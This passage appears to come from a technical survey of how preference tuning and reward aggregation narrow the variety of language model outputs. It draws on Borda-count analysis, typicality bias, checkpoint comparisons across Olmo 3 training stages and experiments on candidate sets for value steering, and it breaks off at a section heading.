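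However, entropy, their measure of output diversity, also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, while the responses more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on responses above it. The standard Llama baseline used β = 1 and ended with a KL divergence of only 0.01 from its reference model, so preference tuning had barely changed it. The experiment therefore shows closer agreement with a reward model, but it doesn't show that preference matching restores variety that ordinary tuning had removed.

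### Pooled raters and the Borda count

A reward gap of ln 1.5 between responses A and B can describe two different populations. In one, every rater slightly prefers A and picks it six times in ten. In the other, 60% of raters always pick A and 40% always pick B. A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns the same gap from either population.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied or the day of the week. They prove that when developers pool choices affected by hidden context, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn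 uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

The reason is fairly simple. At the maximum-likelihood fit, the wins that the model predicts for each response add up to the wins it actually received:

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The left side increases with the reward of response a. A response with a higher average vote must therefore have a higher reward. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution and keeps the same ranking.)

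The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are two responses, but it may not be when there are three. If 60% of raters rank the river metaphor first, the glacier second and a candle third, while the other 40% rank the glacier first, the candle second and the river third, the glacier wins the Borda count even though most raters prefer the river.

| Metaphor | Votes against river | Votes against glacier | Votes against candle | Average |
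|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Glacier | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Candle | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The river beats each rival head to head, but the glacier has the highest average ranking because nobody ranks it last. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives the glacier a reward about 0.31 higher than the river's. If all three are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes about the glacier roughly 95% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures preference tuning inherits from the Borda rule.

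If raters had never seen the candle, the river would have had 98% instead. So varying the candidate set can change which answer the model collapses onto without preventing the collapse, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same. Raters can also exploit this. If the river's supporters falsely claimed to prefer the candle to the glacier, the glacier's average would drop to 40% and the river would win.

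Real preference data don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Developers usually draw the pairs from a model's own responses, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that the model changes as they collect more data. The Borda count is therefore best taken as a guide to the kind of compromise pooling produces.

Votes also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grant lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of users and raises it by twenty points for the other 20%. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points, but users vote 80/20 against it. At β = 0.1, and with equal reference odds, the optimal chatbot leaves the grant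 out about a million times for each time it mentions it.

Recruiting more low-income raters would change that vote, but the comparisons still wouldn't show how much the information is worth to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the hidden context only adds independent noise of the same kind to every response.

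Their remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. HH-RLHF is a good test because some of its raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the combined data don't record which. With one version of the method, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the judgments differ because of something the data don't record. But reinforcement learning still needs one number to maximize, such as the average or a low percentile, so detecting disagreement doesn't by itself make the answers more varied. Another proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, learns separate rewards for different groups of raters.

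### A shared preference for familiar text

Raters may also reduce variety by agreeing with one another. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) proposes that mode collapse comes partly from typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text among responses of equal quality. The paper draws on psychological findings that people come to like what they have met before and judge statements truer when they are easy to process.

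*Verbalized Sampling* represents familiarity by the log probability of a response under the base model and adds it to the reward:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here R_true is the reward that unbiased raters would give, and α is the strength of the bias. (The original also has a noise term that is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels.) Substituting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

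$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\left[R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

For equally good responses, the optimum therefore raises the reference odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2. Odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and the probability of the more familiar response rises from 75% to 90%. If α stays at 0.1 but β is 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the odds become about 177,000 to 1.

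The derivation offers one explanation for why good answers become less varied than they were in the reference model, which equal rewards left unexplained. Even a weak preference for familiar responses, if raters share it, makes the rewards slightly unequal, always in favour of what was already common. With α = 0.1 and reference odds of 3 to 1, the reward gap is 0.11, so raters choose the familiar response 52.7% of the time. A developer would need more than a thousand comparisons to tell that from an even split.

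The explanation doesn't apply where a program awards the same reward to every correct answer. The exponent also holds only when preference tuning starts from the same base model used to measure familiarity. When tuning starts from an SFT model, the bias instead multiplies that model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β.

### How strong is the evidence for typicality bias?

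The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the response with the higher average log probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in log probability to one above it raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

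The formula uses the log probability of the whole response, while the test used the average per token, so the coefficient of 0.57 must be converted before it goes into the formula. For two responses of 200 tokens each, 0.57 on the average is the same as 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. The exponent is then about 1.03 at β = 0.1 and nearly 4 at β = 0.001. Without the conversion, it would be 6.7 at β = 0.1. The test supports a positive α, but it doesn't establish how much sharpening to expect in an actual training run.

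Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other aspects of quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful than a muddled answer with the same facts. If so, part of the estimated α reflects a reasonable preference for clarity. Isolating typicality bias would require responses of equal quality in every respect that matters to the reader, which would be hard to arrange.

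In the paper's supplementary test, five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs across four preference datasets. This is weaker evidence because the test doesn't hold quality constant, and a good language model should assign somewhat higher probability to better text. The test does show that the tilt toward probable text extends beyond human raters. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, agreement was 57.5% to 60.2%, higher than on a set of human-labelled summaries.

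### Would more raters help?

If everyone shares the bias, adding raters only measures it more precisely. If the true rate of preference for the familiar response is 52.7%, a hundred raters may by chance split evenly or favour the other response, but a million will come out very close to 52.7%, and the reward model will learn the bias accurately.

More varied raters could help if different things are familiar to them. If half lean slightly toward the river metaphor and half lean equally toward the glacier, their pooled votes are even and the bias disappears. Raters from forty countries who all grew up with the river metaphor would leave the bias unchanged. A general liking for text that is easy to read probably varies less between people than a liking for particular images, so I expect recruiting varied raters to reduce bias toward particular images more than bias toward readable text. The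 HelpSteer analysis can't test this because it reports one α for all its raters.

Varying the criteria is a more direct approach. If raters judge which metaphor is more surprising, α could become negative. At α = −0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.5, and reference odds of 3 to 1 shrink to about 1.7 to 1. This is a possible mechanism for Xuan's prediction about varied criteria, although a developer who rewards surprise too heavily will get strange answers instead of familiar ones.

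### Raters as evidence and raters as representatives

Whether it is wrong to turn a 60% majority among raters into 98% of a model's answers depends on why the developer asked several people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public.

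When raters supply evidence about a fact, diversity is useful because it makes them less likely to share mistakes. If 101 raters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. It is then reasonable for a model to favour the majority answer more strongly than the raters' 60/40 split. Slocum and colleagues similarly suggest that some overweighting of the majority reduces noise, citing a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of it thought to be random. On this view, the best panel may not be representative of the population. Coyne allows developers to favour raters with relevant expertise and even to exclude the rest.

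Evidence about public opinion is different, because the split itself is the fact to learn. Coyne therefore favours recording the percentage rather than only the winner.

If raters have authority, a group should be included because its members are entitled to a say, whether or not they make the result more accurate. Slocum and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question on how best to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. Suppose raters choose between any two options in proportion to these shares. At β = 0.1, and with equal reference probabilities, the optimal model outputs the minimum wage about 25,000 times as often as the runner-up. Even a perfectly representative panel would produce this result, so 45% of the public would almost never see the answer they favour.

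That isn't automatically unfair. Coyne observes that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, and that people have more reason to accept it when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them. Under a pooled reward, however, the same minority may lose on every prompt, and Coyne suggests that developers might then need to weight votes by group. Xiao and colleagues ask for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. To follow that rule, a developer has to label those prompts separately, because a 60/40 split over the date of a battle and a 60/40 split over tax policy produce the same reward gap.

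## Observation: variety in released models and at each training stage

Real training may not reach the optimum that the algebra describes for a given reward, reference model and β. Sampling from finished models shows how varied their answers are. If a developer has published checkpoints from each training stage, researchers can also look for the stage where the variety disappeared.

### Different models, similar answers

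For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gathered 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They picked 100 that people had confirmed to be open-ended and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. The main results cover 25 of those models.

The average embedding similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. With a more random sampling method, min-p at a temperature of 2, 61% of response pairs were still above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p doesn't increase variety. If they are right, its failure here is little evidence about other ways of changing a finished model's output, such as prompting.

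Different models also gave similar responses. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results with their different-idea pairs and showed that the 0.8 threshold exaggerates the repetition. In the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, rivers and weavers. But when Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models, they found only one common metaphor. The river appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in 3.3%. Time was also an unusually narrow topic. Of the twelve topics they tried, it had the highest similarity among responses from the same model.

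To test how interchangeable the models were, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this number has no baseline, but two reference points are easy to work out. The count would be one if each model had its own distinct answer, and about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable, because authorship would then be random. The models' answers therefore overlap a good deal but still differ systematically from model to model.

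*Artificial Hivemind* does not settle the cause, but lists pretraining data, preference tuning, memorization and contamination with other models' text as candidates. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses, then compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. Ratings and scores agreed less among responses that people rated about equally and among those they disagreed about.

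If a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally, a small β will turn the difference into a strong preference. However, part of the drop in agreement is statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when responses cover a narrower range of quality, and an average of 25 ratings is less precise when raters disagree. The result doesn't show how much of the repetition comes from faulty scores.

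### Models compared with a population

*Artificial Hivemind* has no human baseline for its similarity scores. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared ten open models with people on two tasks for which psychologists had already collected human answers.

In one task, people chose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and gave two answers for each word. The repeated answers make it possible to separate individual uncertainty from differences between people. If everyone is unsure about "obligation", one person's two answers will differ as much as two people's answers do. If people hold steady but different associations, each person's answers will be close together while the group's are spread out. To test whether models could reproduce these differences between people, Murthy and colleagues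 simulated individuals by varying the temperature or the text before the question.

None of the models came close to the human population's variety on the colour task. On the other task, which asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, a few models reached the human level, none of them preference-tuned. In general, preference-tuned versions were about as varied as their untuned or instruction-tuned counterparts, or less varied, though some Gemma models were an exception.

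These comparisons give more direct evidence about the effect of preference tuning than *Artificial Hivemind* does, because they are between related versions of a model. But two released versions can differ in more than one stage of training.

### A narrow default and a lost alternative

A narrow default matters less if the model can still take another view when asked. Dierking and colleagues tested how training affects both the default and this ability. They deliberately tuned the models toward one side themselves, so their results show what post-training can do but not how common the problem is among released models.

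The experiments used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each expressing one end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, one copy of a model was trained toward each end. The experiments used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on the Llama model. The test questions included two topics, work and family, that never appeared in training.

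Under SFT, where every training example favoured one side, the models soon chose that side on nearly all the test questions. At the start, they could usually answer from either side when told to, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this worse. The models kept the ability to answer from the other side for longer when they wrote in their own words than when they picked an option, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

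A model might fail to follow an instruction to take a particular view because it resists the view or because it can't identify which answer expresses it. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to match answers to values without endorsing either. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models also failed at matching. Further training on the matching task alone restored much of their ability to switch sides but mostly left their default answers unchanged, so a developer can repair steerability without making the default answers more varied.

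The researchers also tried changing the default directly, by training a model to earn reward while keeping the views it expresses near proportions the developer chose. In their tests, this raised the reward on one value and moved the model's answers on another closer to those proportions.

### Thirteen checkpoints from one base model

Earlier studies disagreed about which stage of training makes a model's outputs less varied. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk and colleagues reported that summaries were less varied after RLHF than after SFT. Other researchers attributed the loss of variety in stories to DPO, and the loss in reasoning to SFT.

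Karouzos and colleagues could compare the stages directly because the Allen Institute for AI has published Olmo 3 checkpoints from each one. They studied 13 models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model:

- The Think line learned by SFT from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct line went through the same three kinds of training, but its SFT examples came from more sources and left out the reasoning.
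- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards directly to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks covering summarization, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and contested values. They removed any reasoning text before measuring the answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's distance.

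| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety before any preference tuning, so preference tuning can't be the main cause of that loss. In the Instruct line, DPO removed a further 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from Think because little was left. That is probably part of the explanation, but DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety in Instruct (about 37%) than in Think (about 11%). The two lines also used different preference pairs.

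For Instruct, DPO removed 44% of the base model's variety on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, but only 5% on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions. The XSum summaries also got much better, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, which preferred them to the reference summaries 52% of the time before DPO and 94% after.

All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model's outputs would probably be more varied at 1.0, which would make the losses in variety look larger.

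The models lost diversity mainly in meaning. Averaged over the tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective responses to 1.8. On open-ended tasks, though, the wording became more varied, as it did in Think's stories. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think's distinct n-gram score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. The n-gram score fell, however, on the GSM8K arithmetic problems and the MBPP programming exercises.

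### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

The variety of a model's responses can fall because it makes fewer mistakes or because its correct answers become less varied. To distinguish the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. A fall in the second measurement means the correct answers have become more alike.

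On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the distance over all responses fell by 0.318 from the base model to the final Instruct model, from 0.411 to 0.093. Over correct responses it fell by only 0.032, from 0.123 to 0.091. Narrowing among correct programs therefore accounts for about 10% of the total drop. The rest came from eliminating wrong programs, which is a clear improvement, as the base model solved 1.6% of the problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81%.

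Karouzos and colleagues attribute 57% to 64% of the loss on the mathematics tasks to narrowing among correct answers, compared with 38% on MBPP and 83% on IFEval. The MBPP figure is less certain, because the subtraction used above gives 62% when applied to the published averages for Instruct. Each model's average for correct answers also covers only the prompts it got right at least twice, so the base model's average probably covers an easier set of prompts and is not directly comparable. The split is more reliable as a rough ranking of tasks than as exact percentages.

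Variety among correct answers is useful when a user samples 16 solutions and takes the most common answer, because scattered errors tend to be outvoted. On GSM8K, this voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but barely changed Think's 93%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49% on one attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7.

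### Did broader data preserve variety?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when and how sharply variety falls. The Think model learned from two teachers and lost 62% of its variety at SFT, while the Instruct model learned from more sources and lost 38%. This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more sources.

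Instruct's SFT started from the checkpoint that Think's SFT had produced, rather than from the base model. That checkpoint retained 38% of the base model's variety, and the second round of SFT raised this to 62%. This is some of the best evidence in the study that imitation can restore variety as well as remove it. However, the second round also removed the reasoning traces, added examples of software function calls and used different teachers. Any of these changes, or the extra training itself, might have contributed to the increase.

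Instruct's advantage is also uneven across tasks. On the five tasks covering instruction following, stories and contested values, the average loss of variety at SFT was almost the same, 57% for Think and 55% for Instruct. On two of the five, Think's answers were more varied than Instruct's. The difference comes from the other ten tasks, where Think lost about 65% and Instruct about 29%. If breadth of data were the main cause, one would expect it to help most on stories and contested questions, where there are many good answers to learn.

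The broader data did not leave Instruct with more varied views either. Karouzos and colleagues say Think lost 78% on PRISM because its two teacher models could not represent the range of perspectives the task needs, but the final Instruct model also lost 78%.

On some tasks, Instruct's outputs after SFT were more varied than Think's but poor. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were far more varied, yet the judge preferred them to the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% for Think's. Poor quality doesn't explain all of the extra variety, because on algebra problems Instruct had about twice as much variety as Think even among correct answers.

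Reasoning before answering could also explain why the Think models' answers converge. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer at once. They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their results show that in summarization, embedding distance roughly doubled on all three datasets while quality fell sharply. On the other tasks, embedding distance rose by less than 0.05 or fell, so reasoning at the time of answering does not explain most of the collapse.

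Think ended up with 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct with 34%. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the data affected how variety changed during training, but not how much remained at the end. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on the same number of examples in the same format, and change only how many teachers wrote them.

### What RL-Zero kept

The RL-Zero models had changed little on many tasks, so their 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. Their stories were as varied as the base model's output but won only about half of the comparisons against the base model's stories, whereas Think's and Instruct's stories won 97%. None of the RL-Zero rewards concerned story writing, and a developer could have kept the same variety by not training the model. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's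 56%.

A version trained for longer on code scored 66.5% on first attempts at HumanEval, up from 1.6% for the base model. Embedding distance rose slightly across all responses, from 0.41 to 0.44, but fell from 0.12 to 0.07 among correct programs. The second comparison is weak because the base model solved so few problems, but it suggests that a model can keep its overall variety while its correct answers become more alike.

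Variety also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept an average of 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

### The lighthouse keeper

Averages for each training stage can't show which training examples led a model to produce one answer so often. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of one such pattern. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story, using five similar prompts and sampling each prompt 1,000 times per model.

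Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Just over half had a lighthouse, 48% had a keeper, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then searched for these words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four whose data are public. The rates below are per million words.

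| Word | Novels | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,495 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The words were rare in the pretraining data as well. Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, 3,053 (about 4%) contained one of the 11 words. The proportion rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and unsafe material, and so toward Elias.

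Going from 4% to 88% multiplies the odds by about 190. Preference tuning could produce a change of that size from a modest preference. At β = 0.1, the change requires a reward gap of 0.52, which corresponds to raters choosing the lighthouse story 63% of the time. But Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair, so we can't tell from their figures whether lighthouse stories were preferred to the alternatives or whether lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories.

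Imitation may also explain more than the 4% suggests. A model asked simply to "write a story" draws mostly on what it learned from similar requests. Most requests in the data were probably more specific, such as requests for fan fiction about a particular cartoon, which wouldn't lead to a story about a lighthouse keeper. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction. The relevant figure is the proportion of lighthouse stories among responses to prompts like the ones in the test. If that proportion is high, a model could repeat these stories often without any amplification.

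Models also reuse character names in languages other than English. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde collected stories in four languages from 20 models. When they drew two characters at random from one model's stories, the names matched 7.3% of the time on average, as if the model were picking evenly from about 14 names. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made no difference, which fits the result from Olmo 3.

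In the lighthouse study, Hamilton and Mimno found training stories that contain the words, but they did not retrain the model without those stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Even if the 3,053 stories did cause Olmo 3 to write about Elias, it would remain unclear why the other three models write about him too. Hamilton and Mimno think developers probably trained all current models on the same preference data. Developers may also have trained them on lighthouse stories written by earlier models.

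## Experiments that vary the preference data

Comparing released models and checkpoints can't isolate the effect of feedback because they differ in too many other ways. A controlled experiment keeps the starting model and training method fixed and changes only the candidate responses, the raters, the criteria or how disagreement is handled. The experiments below mostly test whether a model has learned a preference, not whether its outputs are diverse.

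### What people choose and what models write

The work on candidate sets starts with a survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). It used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and a request for productivity tips. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three responses expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

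Seventy percent of the prompts tested one of two contrasts that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first is between secular-rational values, such as reason and social change, and traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority. The second is between self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, and survival values, such as economic and physical security. A secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced response 0.5, and a traditional or survival response 0. Each person's score on a contrast was the average score of the responses they chose.

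The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned. People's scores covered every combination of values in all five countries, while the models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both contrasts.

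The 41% figure is weaker evidence of a clash of values than it seems, because each person answered few relevant prompts. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two contrasts, and the main analysis dropped every prompt on which the participant chose the default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves five or six choices each. Someone who picked at random on three prompts per contrast would score at or above the midpoint on both contrasts 40% of the time. So if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint, people with no stable values could have produced a figure close to 41%. The survey better supports the simpler claim that people often chose traditional and survival responses when offered them, and the models rarely wrote them.

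The default was also chosen more often than the 25% expected from random choice, with shares ranging from 35% in India to 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually gave one side of the contrast a second option.

The distributions of human scores were similar across countries, and most of the variation was within each country. For everyday prompts like these, recruiting raters from more countries may therefore add less disagreement than expected. The models' answers changed somewhat with language. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

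### Why similar candidates teach so little

Suppose a rater's reward for a response is *w* times *v*, where *v* measures how traditional the response is and *w* how much the rater likes tradition. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w(v_A-v_B)}}$$

If A and B are equally traditional, the probability is 50% for every value of *w*. The rater may still prefer A for its length or tone, but the choice contains no information about *w*, so raters with opposite views on religion would produce the same preference data as raters who agree.

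Comparing candidates whose *v* values differ only slightly gives little information about *w*. The information from one comparison is p(1−p)(v_A−v_B)², where p is the probability above. If a weak preference keeps p near 50%, candidates that differ by 0.1 require about a hundred times as many comparisons as candidates that differ by 1 to estimate *w* equally precisely.

The same problem affects the language model directly. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text, so the adjustments nearly cancel when the two texts are nearly identical. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses from the model being trained and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the responses score the same, none is above average and the reward produces no update.

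Developers usually sample each candidate independently. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four independent samples from one model and found at least one traditional response in 15% of sets and at least one survival response in 30%, averaged over models. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these shares. If every draw had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need 23 draws per set to find a traditional response in 60% of sets. In practice, more draws would be needed because the chance differs between prompts and models.

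Negatively correlated sampling reached 60% with four responses. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write all four at once and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The earlier responses are in the model's context while it writes the later ones, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets with a survival response rose to 53%.

### One model, 21 models, or one model asked for variety

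To test whether varied candidates improve training, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to language models, often about values, and chose between their responses. In PRISM, each person's first message went to several of 21 models, so the original responses already had many authors. The researchers compared three kinds of candidate set for the same prompts:

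- independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- the original PRISM responses from 21 models
- four responses that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together, with the request for diverse values

To simulate a rater with fixed values, GPT-4o then chose the candidate that most strongly expressed each of the four values. The researchers used its choices to train Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 5,463 prompts. On 608 other prompts, GPT-4o compared each tuned model's response with the original model's and chose the one that better expressed the target value. The table gives the win rates after SFT and DPO, with the smaller model first.

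| Target value | One model | 21 models | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

Candidates from 21 models were barely more useful than candidates from one, as one would expect if the 21 models mostly share the same values. Zhang and colleagues summarize the fine-tuning results as a jump from near chance (a win rate of about 50%) to around 70–90%. That summary is fairly accurate for three of the values, but for secular-rational values the win rate was between 55% and 70% across SFT, DPO and GRPO.

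The low secular-rational figures probably reflect ties. Without ties, a 64% win rate over 608 comparisons would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The reported error is 1.1, so the judge must have called many comparisons ties, presumably scored as half a win each. On that assumption, the larger model tuned with DPO on varied candidates differed from the original in roughly 37% of comparisons and won nearly nine in ten of those. For SFT on independent samples from one model, the same calculation gives a difference in only about 2% of comparisons, so this training hardly changed the values in the model's answers.

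The GRPO results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the penalty β separately for each run. They often used 0.4 with independently sampled candidates and 0.1 or 0.05 with varied ones. A smaller penalty lets a model move further toward the target. But varied candidates also did better where β was the same. When the smaller model was tuned toward traditional values at β = 0.1, it won 83% of the time with varied candidates and 51% with independent samples from one model.

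SFT also improved, with win rates for traditional values rising from about 50% to 70%. Because SFT never uses the rejected responses, part of the benefit must come from having a clearly traditional response to imitate, not only from the contrast between candidates.

Giving the models ten examples in the prompt, without any training, worked well only for self-expression. With varied candidates, the win rates for self-expression were 77% and 86%, compared with 77% and 70% after SFT. No win rate for the other three values reached 60%. For survival values, the smaller model won only 43% of the time with varied candidates, compared with 49% when the candidates came from 21 models.

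### A win rate is not a measure of variety

GPT-4o both chose the training responses and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues defend this by saying that the experiment tests whether training can recover the judge's preferences, whatever they are. This defense is reasonable for comparing candidate sets, and GPT-4o agreed with hand labels on 78% to 86% of a small test set. But no people judged the tuned models, so the win rates may partly reflect wording that GPT-4o associates with a value.

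More importantly for this question, each tuned model learned a single value. A model that always answered in favour of self-expression could win 96% of its comparisons while its answers became more alike. The experiment shows that varied candidates make it possible to steer a model toward a value, but it did not measure output diversity after training, and no training set combined raters with opposing values.

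If a developer did pool such raters, more varied candidates could make the optimal policy less varied. Suppose the raters split 60/40 over values. If the candidates are similar, the split barely affects the ratings, so the learned reward gap is near zero and the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds. Once the candidates differ on those values, the split appears in the ratings, and with a small β the optimal policy almost always gives the response the majority prefers. The data would include the minority's preference, but the developer would still need an aggregation method that doesn't discard it.

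The study contains some incidental evidence about collapse. With DPO at β = 0.05, the larger model tuned toward self-expression began counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") or repeating itself, so the researchers raised β to 0.2. Under GRPO, models trained on independently sampled candidates for survival and traditional values tended to collapse into refusals. At low β, those trained on the original PRISM responses answered "no" to almost everything. Runs with varied candidates worked at lower β, so they may be less prone to collapse. However, the researchers were choosing workable settings and did not compare collapse rates.

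### The Community Alignment dataset

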